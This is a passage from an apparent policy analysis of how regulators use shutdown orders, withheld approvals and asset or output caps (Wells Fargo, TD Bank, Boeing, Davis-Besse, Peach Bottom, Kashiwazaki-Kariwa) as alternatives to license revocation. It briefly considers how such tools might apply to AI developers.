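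TD Bank's plea in October 2024 was structured more ingeniously. Three criminal networks had laundered more than $670 million through the Canadian group's American bank. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the bank pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions, and launder money. The count came under section 371 of title 18, the general federal conspiracy statute, which the 1992 law doesn't mention. The bank's parent, a holding company with no bank charter to lose, pleaded guilty to the program and reporting offenses themselves.

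Prosecutors could have charged TD under section 1956(h), the money-laundering statute's own conspiracy offense. A conviction under it would have been a conviction under section 1956, and the Comptroller would then have had to begin proceedings against the bank. TD admitted conspiring to launder money but avoided the hearing because prosecutors charged the conspiracy under a different section.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) called the charges "absurd legal gymnastics" in a letter to the attorney general. She argued that dividing them between the bank and its parent had ruled out both the mandatory hearing and the optional one. The Department of Justice confirmed in its reply that December that it had consulted the Comptroller's office, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and Canada's bank regulator, partly to learn what collateral consequences its action might have. It didn't say whether prosecutors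 had picked the charge to protect the charter. Warren is probably right that they did, since the plea agreement lists possible harm to employees, investors and customers among the reasons for its terms.

TD paid about $3.09 billion to prosecutors and regulators, accepted a cap on its American assets, and agreed to admit an independent monitor for three years. The government placed an outsider inside the bank without formally putting its charter at risk. The threat of losing the charter may have helped, because a bank that could face a hearing on its charter has a strong reason to accept almost any other terms, but the public record doesn't show how much it mattered.

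These cases fit a weakness that Ayres and Braithwaite described in automatic sanctions, which is that people avoid triggering a penalty they consider excessive. Congress left the Comptroller no choice about holding the hearing, but prosecutors could still choose the charge. They also had less reason than a bank regulator to care how the law affected later inspections.

### The FDIC draft

Rohit Chopra, who sat on the FDIC's board as head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tried to close the gap in December 2024. His discussion draft, *FDIC Enforcement Policy*, proposed that the FDIC start proceedings to end a bank's insurance after any conviction related to money laundering, including one for conspiracy. Where the 1992 law didn't apply, the agency would use its older power to end the insurance of a bank that breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. The draft also said the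 FDIC might act against a bank when its holding company was the one convicted.

Chopra supported the draft in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, arguing that plea agreements had been designed to "technically sidestep" the triggers. He stressed that proceedings could end in a milder outcome, such as a ban on opening new insured accounts, and that Congress had not listed a bank's size among the factors. The list does omit size, but a bank with many branches could still cite its importance indirectly, through the factor on local access to deposits and credit.

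Daniel Stipano, a bank lawyer, told American Banker that the uncertainty of a hearing would probably start a run and cause the bank to fail, even if it eventually won (*Chopra calls on FDIC to step up AML enforcement after TD case*). He had worked on money-laundering rules and enforcement at the Comptroller's office for 30 years. He also expected criminal cases to become harder to settle.

The fear of a run is plausible. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, mostly because their balances were far above the insurance limit. A bank whose customers were nearly all fully insured would be safer, though news that the insurance might end could lead even them to withdraw their money. If the hearing alone can destroy a bank, it is useless as a warning, and the milder outcomes Chopra described would come too late to save the bank.

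Stipano's second point is the stronger objection to the draft. Chopra was right that prosecutors had made the law optional, but his remedy would have given them a reason to avoid any conviction related to money laundering, whichever section of the law it fell under. They could have done so with another deferred prosecution agreement like HSBC's. It might have worked better to let the Comptroller automatically restrict a convicted bank's growth without revoking its charter.

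The FDIC board doesn't appear to have adopted the draft. Chopra lost his seat when President Trump dismissed him from the consumer bureau on February 1, 2025.

Regulators have continued to rely on fines. Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports that Bank of America admitted to the Treasury's financial crimes office that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. The penalties included $750 million for the Comptroller's office, the largest fine in the office's history. The Comptroller could have opened proceedings against the bank's charter if the bank had made the same admission in a criminal guilty plea, but not when it did so in a civil settlement. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that American Express paid $350 million over failings at its banking unit.

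The most recent public demand for revocation concerned a much smaller bank. United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank with about $1 billion in assets, switched to a national charter while it was under a Federal Reserve order over its money-laundering controls. The order couldn't trigger the 1992 law because it wasn't a conviction. Sanneh (2026), in *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter*, reported that Warren challenged the decision to let the bank switch in a letter of August 6, 2026. Four weeks later, Campbell (2026), in *Fed ends enforcement action against United Texas Bank*, reported that the Federal Reserve had closed its case.

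### Small companies do lose their licenses

Regulators act more boldly against companies that few people depend on. In January 1974, a small plane flown by Air East, a commuter airline in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, crashed and killed 12 people. The FAA investigated, found repeated safety violations and revoked the airline's certificate by emergency order. A federal appeals court upheld the revocation the next year.

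The section of the Atomic Energy Act that covers reactors also applies to the roughly 2,000 hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms that hold NRC licenses to use radioactive materials. In January 1993, the commission suspended the license of Oncology Services Corporation, which ran cancer clinics, after staff at one of them left a radioactive source inside a patient, who died. Suspending a clinic's license is hard on its patients, but other hospitals can usually treat them. An aircraft repair shop is even easier to replace, since the FAA has certified nearly 5,000 of them.

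The European Central Bank has withdrawn the licenses of three tiny banks over money laundering: Versobank in Estonia and Pilatus Bank in Malta in 2018, and AAB Bank in Austria in 2019. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, handled far more suspicious money than those three could have. Its Estonian branch let through about €200 billion in payments from foreign customers, and many of the payments were suspicious. Estonia ordered the branch to close in 2019, but the parent bank kept its Danish license.

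Size is only part of the explanation. Broadway National Bank, a small bank in New York, pleaded guilty in 2002 to three felonies, including failure to maintain an anti-money-laundering program. The Comptroller could have opened proceedings under the 1992 law, and closing the bank would hardly have affected the wider financial system, but it kept its charter. American bank supervisors seem to dislike using this power whatever the bank's size, perhaps because they would rather repair or sell a bank than explain to its depositors why they are closing it.

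Supervisors find it easier to refuse a new charter than to revoke an existing one. In 2026, the Comptroller's office denied a national trust bank application from Wise, a London-based payments company, partly because of state regulators' actions over its money-laundering controls, according to Banking Dive. A refusal doesn't disrupt existing accounts, and the applicant can try again, as Wise said it would.

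These cases don't yield a rate, because the agencies' enforcement records are not organized to compare serious violations by small and large licensees.

### Failed banks and continuity of service

Regulators often close banks that have run out of money or soon will. Between 2008 and 2012, 465 insured American banks failed, and each ceased to exist as an independent bank. Regulators close failed banks to protect depositors and the insurance fund, not to punish the banks, even if the closure follows misconduct. Counting these failures as revocations would give a badly misleading picture of how regulators respond to disobedience.

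The failures show that closing a bank need not interrupt its services. The authority that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, to take control and wind up the business. The FDIC has usually sought bids in secret beforehand, and the winning bidder takes over the deposits and often the branches. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can create a temporary "bridge" bank to hold the accounts. Customers typically regain full service by the next business day.

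Regulators can close even a very large bank and keep its branches open under a new owner. Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, failed on a Thursday evening in September 2008, and its branches opened on Friday as part of JPMorgan Chase. Shareholders lost nearly everything, while most depositors noticed little beyond the new owner's name. Under the model of refusal, this combination of near-total loss for the company and little disruption for customers makes a threat of closure believable.

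Regulators could also appoint a receiver for a solvent bank that misbehaves. Several of the grounds listed in section 1821(c)(5) of title 12 have nothing to do with insolvency, including a money-laundering conviction and any refusal to let examiners inspect the bank's books and records. For a national bank, the Comptroller can act without prior notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 30 days to go to court. American banking law therefore has a direct sanction for keeping inspectors out and a tested way of protecting the bank's customers when it is used.

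In 1999, while examiners were investigating the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, an executive had large quantities of the bank's records buried on a ranch. The Comptroller's office closed the bank that September, after examiners discovered that it no longer owned about $515 million of the loans on its books. Two executives went to prison for obstructing the examination. The bank was insolvent when it was closed, so we can't tell from this case whether the Comptroller would have closed a healthy bank for hiding its records. But the case suggests that when a company goes to great lengths to obstruct inspectors, what it is hiding may be enough reason to close it.

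Deposits are easy to transfer when a bank loses its charter, because a dollar in one bank is worth the same as a dollar in another and the FDIC has money, staff and decades of practice. The largest banks would still be a problem, since hardly anyone could buy JPMorgan Chase. The 1954 provision for running a reactor after revocation has no comparable history of use, and Section 44709 does not specify who would build Boeing's aircraft if the FAA revoked the company's certificate.

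### Arthur Andersen and the fear of collateral damage

Officials who hesitate to ruin a large company often have Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In March 2002, the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules bar convicted felons from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States and 85,000 worldwide.

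In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then there was no business left to restore. This is an alarming precedent for a regulator considering revocation, because a large company lost its permission to work over an obstruction conviction that did not stand.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff disputed the idea that criminal convictions destroy companies. He looked at publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Large banks have since survived guilty pleas too. Credit Suisse, for example, kept its New York license after pleading guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes.

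Markoff's finding is good evidence that prosecutors exaggerate the danger of a conviction, but it is subject to selection bias. Prosecutors spare companies that they expect a conviction to destroy, as they did with HSBC, so the companies they did convict were probably better able to survive one. The finding is also weak evidence about revocation, because most companies can keep selling their products after a conviction. Andersen lost the right to do its main work, while Credit Suisse survived partly because its regulators let it keep its licenses.

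Andersen was also losing clients before the indictment, because few companies wanted Enron's auditor to vouch for their accounts. Its reputation was nearly gone by the time the SEC's rule put it out of business, and a healthier company might have lasted long enough to win its appeal.

Andersen's collapse harmed the public less than might be expected. Its clients found new auditors within months, and many of its partners and staff moved to rivals with them. But only four accounting firms able to audit the largest companies remained, which made it harder to consider closing another. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department let it sign a deferred prosecution agreement, and KPMG paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor.

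## Shutdown orders and withheld approvals that leave the license in force

A regulator unwilling to revoke a large company's license can still stop the company's work temporarily by ordering a shutdown or, in some industries, by withholding the approval each product needs.

### How a shutdown order works

The NRC can order a shutdown by modifying a reactor's license to forbid operation until the company meets stated conditions. Its staff drafted such an order in November 2001 for Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the corroded reactor lid. The director of the office that oversees reactors could sign the order alone, so the commission's senior staff official sent the draft to the five commissioners only for their information (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*).

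The draft order would have required the company to shut down the reactor by December 31, inspect it, and keep it shut down until NRC staff accepted the results. It would have taken effect as soon as the director signed it. The company could have demanded a hearing within 20 days, but the order would have stayed in force in the meantime unless the company showed that the order rested on mere suspicion or error. The director could have relaxed any of the conditions if the company gave a good reason.

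The NRC uses the same procedure for shutdown orders and revocations, so under the rules a shutdown isn't much quicker than revocation. Officials are more willing to order a shutdown because they can reverse it.

### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A week later, the NRC gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The other reactor was already down for refueling. Investigators had found that staff had slept or neglected their duties at times over at least five months, and that managers had either condoned it or should have known.

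The order required the company to submit a detailed plan for complying with NRC rules before it could ask to restart either reactor. Two years later, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant reopen. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that 24 of the 39 operators had worked there before the shutdown, and that the company had retrained all of them and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

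The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, mostly for changes to the plant and for replacement electricity. That total included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. Between 1970 and 1987, the company had paid only $485,000 in penalties over the plant. A shutdown can therefore hurt a company far more than the fines regulators ordinarily impose.

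The company couldn't be sure what would end the shutdown. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable. But it also found that the NRC had no criteria for what a company must do after a shutdown. This vagueness lets a regulator add demands as it learns more about the plant. It also gives the company less reason to cooperate, because nobody can promise that the next concession will be the last. A regulator that wants access can avoid this problem by stating exactly which records or systems the company must open.

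The NRC responded less firmly in 2007, when it learned that security guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom but left the reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* that there was no apparent reason for treating the two cases so differently. The difference is defensible, because a sleeping guard is less immediately dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator. Still, a company that breaks a rule can't assume that a shutdown will follow, even at a plant the NRC has shut down before.

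### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 to 2023

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) kept Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, idle for two years and eight months without revoking TEPCO's permission to run it. TEPCO also owns Fukushima Daiichi, the plant that suffered meltdowns in 2011. In September 2020, an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa used a colleague's ID card to enter the control room. In early 2021, TEPCO reported that equipment for detecting intruders had failed at more than a dozen places on the site. The NRA gave these failures the worst of its four ratings.

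The NRA first withheld an approval by suspending the inspections that TEPCO needed before it could load fuel into one of the reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. It gave notice of a formal order on March 31, 2021, and issued it two weeks later. The order, quoted in TEPCO's *Receipt of Order Issued by NRA in Accordance with Article 43.3.23* (2021), barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until the NRA returned the plant to Category 1, the inspection category for operators it trusts to make their own improvements. The plant was then in Category 4, for serious or lasting deterioration.

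TEPCO had to satisfy the inspectors to get out of Category 4. The inspectors spent 4,268 hours on additional inspections before the NRA lifted the ban on December 27, 2023, according to the industry association JAIF. This is a useful model for a regulator that wants access. TEPCO had a strong reason to help the inspectors, because it could regain the use of its plant only by letting them see that security had improved.

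The NRA also reconsidered whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant, and concluded on the same day that it was. An operator that failed such a review would be unlikely to keep its permission. But the NRA had obtained years of inspections and changes to TEPCO's security without having to take the harsher step of revoking the company's permission.

*NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* (World Nuclear News) put the value of restarting two of the seven reactors at about ¥100 billion ($706 million) a year. On that estimate, the ban cost TEPCO at most ¥270 billion. The true figure is hard to isolate but probably much lower, because TEPCO also needed the consent of local governments to restart the reactors. It didn't restart the first one until early 2026 (Yamaguchi 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's*).

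The two reactors had been idle since 2011 and 2012, so the NRA's decision didn't cut off electricity that anyone was using. That made it easier than the NRC's decision at Peach Bottom, much as refusing a new bank charter is easier than revoking an existing one.

### The grounding of the 737-9

On January 6, 2024, the day after the panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), airlines had to inspect the door panels and their fasteners before each aircraft could fly again. The agency expected each inspection to take four to eight hours.

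The aircraft stayed on the ground for much longer than that, because the FAA had to decide how to inspect them. It announced an approved method on January 8, but by the next day Boeing was revising its instructions. The FAA then asked for results from 40 aircraft before it would approve a final version. Airlines began flying the 737-9 again on January 26, about three weeks after the blowout.

The FAA's order bound the airlines, which had done nothing wrong, but Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in compensation. The order applied only to aircraft with the suspect panel, so airlines could keep flying their other Boeings. The FAA could act within a day because it didn't have to decide who was to blame or whether Boeing should keep its production certificate.

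Grounding aircraft is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than with an uncooperative company. If Boeing had refused to hand over factory records, the FAA would have struggled to justify grounding aircraft it had no reason to think unsafe, and would have needed a sanction on Boeing's production or sales instead.

### Approval for each aircraft

Every new American airliner needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can keep an aircraft out of service by declining to issue one, and Boeing then has to persuade the agency that the aircraft is fit to fly.

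This power is weak if the company effectively approves its own products. The FAA lets authorized employees of large manufacturers perform some of its functions. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) criticized this arrangement in a letter to the agency, citing a House investigation of the 737 MAX. The investigation found several instances in which Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf failed to give it important information. Two of the aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

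In November 2019, the FAA took over issuing certificates for every new 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022, after production defects had interrupted deliveries. Boeing kept its production certificate throughout, but it delivered no 787s between May 2021 and August 2022, while the FAA waited for an inspection plan it could accept. In January 2022, Boeing recorded a $3.5 billion charge, mainly for the delays and for compensation to customers.

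In 2023, FAA officials wanted to let Boeing resume issuing certificates, but the blowout occurred before senior officials could approve the change, according to Shepardson (2025), in *US FAA not currently considering lifting Boeing 737 MAX production cap*. In June 2025, the agency's acting head said he wasn't discussing a change. That September, the FAA began letting Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible way to restore trust, because the FAA can compare its own findings with Boeing's and take the work back if they differ.

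Issuing the certificates didn't guarantee that the FAA would find defects. The agency was already certifying each 737 MAX when it approved the Alaska Airlines aircraft, which was missing four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA learned more by sending a team to audit production for six weeks. Grassley reported that Boeing failed 33 of the audit's 89 product checks. Per-unit approval gives a regulator strong leverage to demand access, but inspectors still have to check the right things.

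Withholding approval also works best when products come off a production line one at a time. A regulator could withhold approval for individual releases of an AI model, but the developer could keep using an unreleased model internally, whereas Boeing earns very little from an airliner it hasn't delivered.

### The meat inspection mark

The US Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids companies to sell meat in interstate commerce unless an inspector from the Food Safety and Inspection Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, has passed it. The inspector's mark shows that the meat passed. At slaughterhouses, inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, so the plant can't lawfully operate without them. Inspectors ordinarily visit plants that only process meat, such as sausage factories, at least once per shift.

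The Act entitles inspectors to enter every part of a plant at any hour. A company that locked them out would be unable to sell what it made that day. The Idaho business owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's* could keep working while he fought the inspection in court, but a meatpacker would lose money for as long as the dispute lasted. The government wouldn't need to prove that the refusal deserved a penalty or persuade a judge to impose one.

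The service's rules also let it withhold the mark or suspend inspection without prior notice if a company admits inspectors but its employees threaten them or interfere with their work. Withdrawing inspection permanently would have much the same effect as revocation, and the service must first file a formal complaint and offer the company a hearing. It can use the temporary measure first and keep the slower procedure for companies that won't change.

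This arrangement obliges the government to keep supplying inspectors. In February 2013, the Department of Agriculture warned that budget cuts might force it to furlough its inspectors for up to 15 days. It estimated that this would close about 6,300 plants and cost more than $10 billion in lost production. The following month, Congress found the money to keep them at work. The government could not accept closing the whole industry, but the service can stop a single plant with much less harm to the public because shops can usually buy meat elsewhere.

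Withholding the mark is less effective against partial obstruction. A company that shuts the inspector out doesn't get the mark, but one that falsifies its temperature records may still get it if the inspector doesn't notice.

### Why regulators prefer these measures to revocation

Officials need less evidence to stop a company if they can reverse a mistaken order. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom on initial findings. Revoking the license that early would have been reckless, because the investigation was unfinished and the company could still replace its managers and retrain its operators.

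Limiting a stoppage to one plant or product also reduces the harm to the public. Philadelphia Electric bought replacement power, and airlines rearranged their schedules around the missing 737-9s. Under the model of refusal, this makes the regulator more likely to act.

The company also loses more the longer it holds out. Peach Bottom's shutdown cost its owner an average of about $340,000 a day. Schelling advised dividing a large threat into smaller ones, and a shutdown does this without the regulator having to impose a new penalty each day.

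These stoppages show that regulators will stop even very large companies for weeks or years. None of them began because a company had turned inspectors away, so they don't directly prove that a shutdown can force a company to let inspectors in. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa comes closest, since TEPCO had to undergo lengthy inspections to end the ban.

### How Davis-Besse's operator avoided a shutdown order

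Because shutdowns are flexible, regulators can easily order them, but can also easily give them up in negotiations. In 2001, the NRC learned of dangerous cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. That August, it asked the operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify a delay. A thorough inspection required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

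FirstEnergy had a weak case for waiting. Nine of the ten other high-risk plants that had recently inspected their nozzles had found cracks, and all six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had leaks. FirstEnergy had examined only 45 of the reactor's 69 nozzles in 2000, and it had never examined four of them. The company told the NRC that an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

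GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes how the NRC gave way. At the end of November, the agency told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted the offer within days. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", and the agency later discovered that the assigned operator would have other duties. The agreed shutdown date was nearly seven weeks after the NRC's original deadline, though it still meant that FirstEnergy gave up about six weeks of operation.

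In March, after Davis-Besse had shut down for refueling, workers found the corrosion. The coolant was still held in by a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The plant had been running in roughly that condition during the extra weeks the NRC had allowed.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He pointed out that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out running until February, and that the nozzle cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted. GAO found no records that could settle the question of motive. Meserve was right that the staff didn't know about the corrosion, but his defense overlooks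 that inspections are partly meant to find problems nobody has predicted.

The staff's estimate of the danger was also shaky. They put the chance that a nozzle would fail and release coolant at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor's core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a chance of core damage of roughly 1 in 18,500 a year. GAO said this exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts, which NRC (2004) denied. GAO's consultants thought the uncertainty was so large that the estimate was of questionable value. FirstEnergy could have reduced that uncertainty by inspecting the nozzles, but it was asking to delay the inspection.

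GAO found a similar problem with the evidence for a shutdown. NRC officials believed that to order a shutdown for breach of the license, they needed direct proof of a leak, which they couldn't get while the reactor was running. Meserve replied that the draft order required no such proof because it rested on a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The draft's wording supports Meserve. Yet the director who would have signed it told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Meserve said that no senior colleague remembered the director raising those doubts. If the director's account is correct, the order was a bluff, though it brought the shutdown forward by six weeks.

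The NRC was much firmer once the reactor had stopped. On March 13, 2002, it sent FirstEnergy a letter listing six commitments the company had to meet before restarting, and it later added a long checklist. The plant stayed shut until March 2004. Associated Press' *Ohio Nuclear Plant Is Back Online* (2004) put the cost of repairs and replacement power at about $600 million, many times what FirstEnergy later paid in penalties. The NRC also made yearly independent assessments for five years a condition of restarting, according to its *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004).

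The discovery of the corrosion explains much of this firmness, but the NRC's bargaining position had also improved. In November the NRC had to justify stopping a plant that was supplying electricity. By March the plant was already shut, and FirstEnergy had to justify restarting it. The NRC could have put that burden on FirstEnergy from the start by allowing the reactor to run past December 31 only if it had been inspected before then. FirstEnergy would then have had to win an exemption before the deadline or shut down.

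## Output caps, asset caps and orders with conditions

A regulator that doesn't want to stop a company can limit its growth instead. Under an output cap, the company can keep serving its existing customers but can't expand beyond a fixed total. The cap costs the company little at first, but the loss grows as rivals win the business it has to turn away, until it meets the regulator's conditions.

A cap needs a measure that both the regulator and the company can check. Banks report their total assets every quarter, and Boeing can't hide how many airliners leave its factories. An AI developer has no equally obvious measure of output, so a regulator would have to choose among imperfect ones, such as users, revenue or computing power.

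American regulators have capped three large businesses since 2018:

| | Wells Fargo | TD Bank's US banks | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Federal Reserve | Comptroller of the Currency | FAA |
| Legal basis | 12 USC 1818(b), with the bank's consent | 12 USC 1818(b), with the bank's consent | Probably the FAA's power over the production certificate |
| Limit | $1.95 trillion in assets | $434 billion in assets | 38 aircraft a month, then 42 (October 2025) and 47 (May 2026) |
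| In force | February 2018 to June 2025 | Since October 2024 | Since January 2024 |
| What ends it | The Federal Reserve accepts the bank's reforms after an outside review | The bank complies with the whole order and the Comptroller ends it | The FAA approves each increase after reviewing production |
| Estimated cost | $36 billion in missed profits | No good estimate of missed profits; $561 million spent on repairs in 2026 | No good estimate, but probably small |

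### Wells Fargo's seven years

In 2016, the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, and more scandals followed. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their end-of-2017 level. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo, Federal* (2018).

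The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit plans for a stronger board and better control of risk. Once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and hire outside experts to review the results. The asset cap would end when the Federal Reserve was satisfied with that review.

The order told the bank to complete the review by September 30, 2018. Judging by Levitt's February 2025 Bloomberg article, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, the bank submitted one about six years late. Executives had expected to finish within a year or so, but they kept finding new problems, such as a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. They also spent months agreeing with the Federal Reserve on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a reform. The Federal Reserve lifted the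 cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The cap clearly restrained Wells Fargo. Its assets barely changed between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while every other large US bank grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, an analysis by Risk.net. If Wells Fargo had matched the slowest-growing of them, it would have added about $360 billion. Once free of the cap, it added $82 billion in one quarter (*Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*).

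The cap did much less harm at first. Wells Fargo made room under it by pushing out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in early 2018, as *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reported. It also held less cash and made more short-term loans backed by securities, according to *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. A bank can do this for a while because it can replace assets that earn very little with ones that earn more, without growing.

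The pandemic then filled other banks with new deposits, while Wells Fargo's executives met daily to keep the bank under the limit. In August 2020, Bloomberg estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo roughly $4 billion in profits (InvestmentNews, *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*, 2020). By February 2025, Bloomberg's estimate had reached $36 billion. If the two figures are comparable, the cap cost about $1.6 billion a year in its first two and a half years and about $7 billion a year after that.

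Bloomberg's $36 billion estimate is probably too high. Bloomberg assumed that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals, but a bank known for opening fake accounts would have lost some customers anyway. Its managers were also busy resolving regulatory problems, which the chief executive said cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Unchained Wells Fargo Heads Into 2026 With Fresh Momentum*. Other regulators' orders would have required much of that work. Even half of Bloomberg's figure would still be far more than regulators usually collect in fines.

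Wells Fargo did not foresee a loss of this size. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Hobbled By The Fed, $400M In Profits At Risk* reported that the bank expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. In the following months, more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them. A threat in 2017 to cap Wells Fargo's assets would therefore have influenced it much less than the same threat would influence a bank today.

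The cap also did some harm to the public, because a cap protects the service customers already have but doesn't guarantee them new loans in an emergency. In April 2020, the government began offering emergency loans to small businesses through banks, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of them under the cap. The Federal Reserve agreed to relax the cap for these loans. By the time the program's first $349 billion ran out days later, the bank had arranged only about $120 million, which infuriated its small-business customers.

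The Federal Reserve had got a much quicker result from Wells Fargo with a smaller restriction. In 2016, the bank twice failed a review of its "living will", a document explaining how the authorities could wind it down in a crisis. The Federal Reserve barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units. Levitt reports that the bank produced an acceptable version within months. The bank had not refused to hand anything over, but the comparison is still useful because it could rewrite a document far faster than it could rebuild its management. A company that has to open its files to end a cap could likewise do so in weeks, so a delay of seven years would be hard to justify.

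### TD Bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks in October 2024, when the group settled the money-laundering cases against it. The limit was $434 billion, the banks' total at the end of September. The cap doesn't apply to TD's investment bank or to its Canadian and other foreign businesses, according to Monitor Daily's *TD Bank Resolves AML Investigations*.

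The OCC seems to have learned from Wells Fargo's slow progress. Its *Consent Order* (2024) allows it to make TD shrink if the bank misses the agreed compliance deadline. The first cut could be up to 7% of assets, or about $30 billion if TD is at its asset cap. The OCC can then demand up to another 7% for each further year of noncompliance. Schelling recommended dividing threats into steps like these, and the bank knows in advance how large each step could be.

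TD's cap is also harder to lift than Wells Fargo's was. Wells Fargo's cap ended while other parts of its order remained in force, but TD must comply with everything the OCC can act on and wait for the OCC to end the order. The OCC must first verify that the repairs work and allow enough time to see whether they last. The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026) that TD's chief executive expects to complete management's share of the work in 2027, so the cap will probably last longer than that. The OCC can suspend the cap in unusual circumstances, which might avoid a repeat of Wells Fargo's trouble with emergency loans.

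So far the cap seems to have restrained TD less than Wells Fargo. TD planned to shrink its American assets by about 10%, largely by giving up low-earning investments and loans, which left it room to lend to more profitable customers. In August 2026, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported that profits at the American business were growing rapidly. TD can evidently afford its money-laundering controls, on which it spent $561 million in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027.

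The OCC's power over new branches may matter more than the limit on assets. TD wants to open 100 American branches by the end of 2028, and under the order it can't open any without the OCC's written consent. If TD falls behind on its repairs, the OCC can delay an expansion that the bank has already promised its investors.

### Boeing's limit of 38 a month

After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. That May, the FAA (2024) listed this among its actions as having "halted production expansion", but didn't say which law it relied on. The agency can amend a production certificate under Section 44709, and Boeing had little reason to challenge the cap in court because it needed the FAA's approval for every new aircraft.

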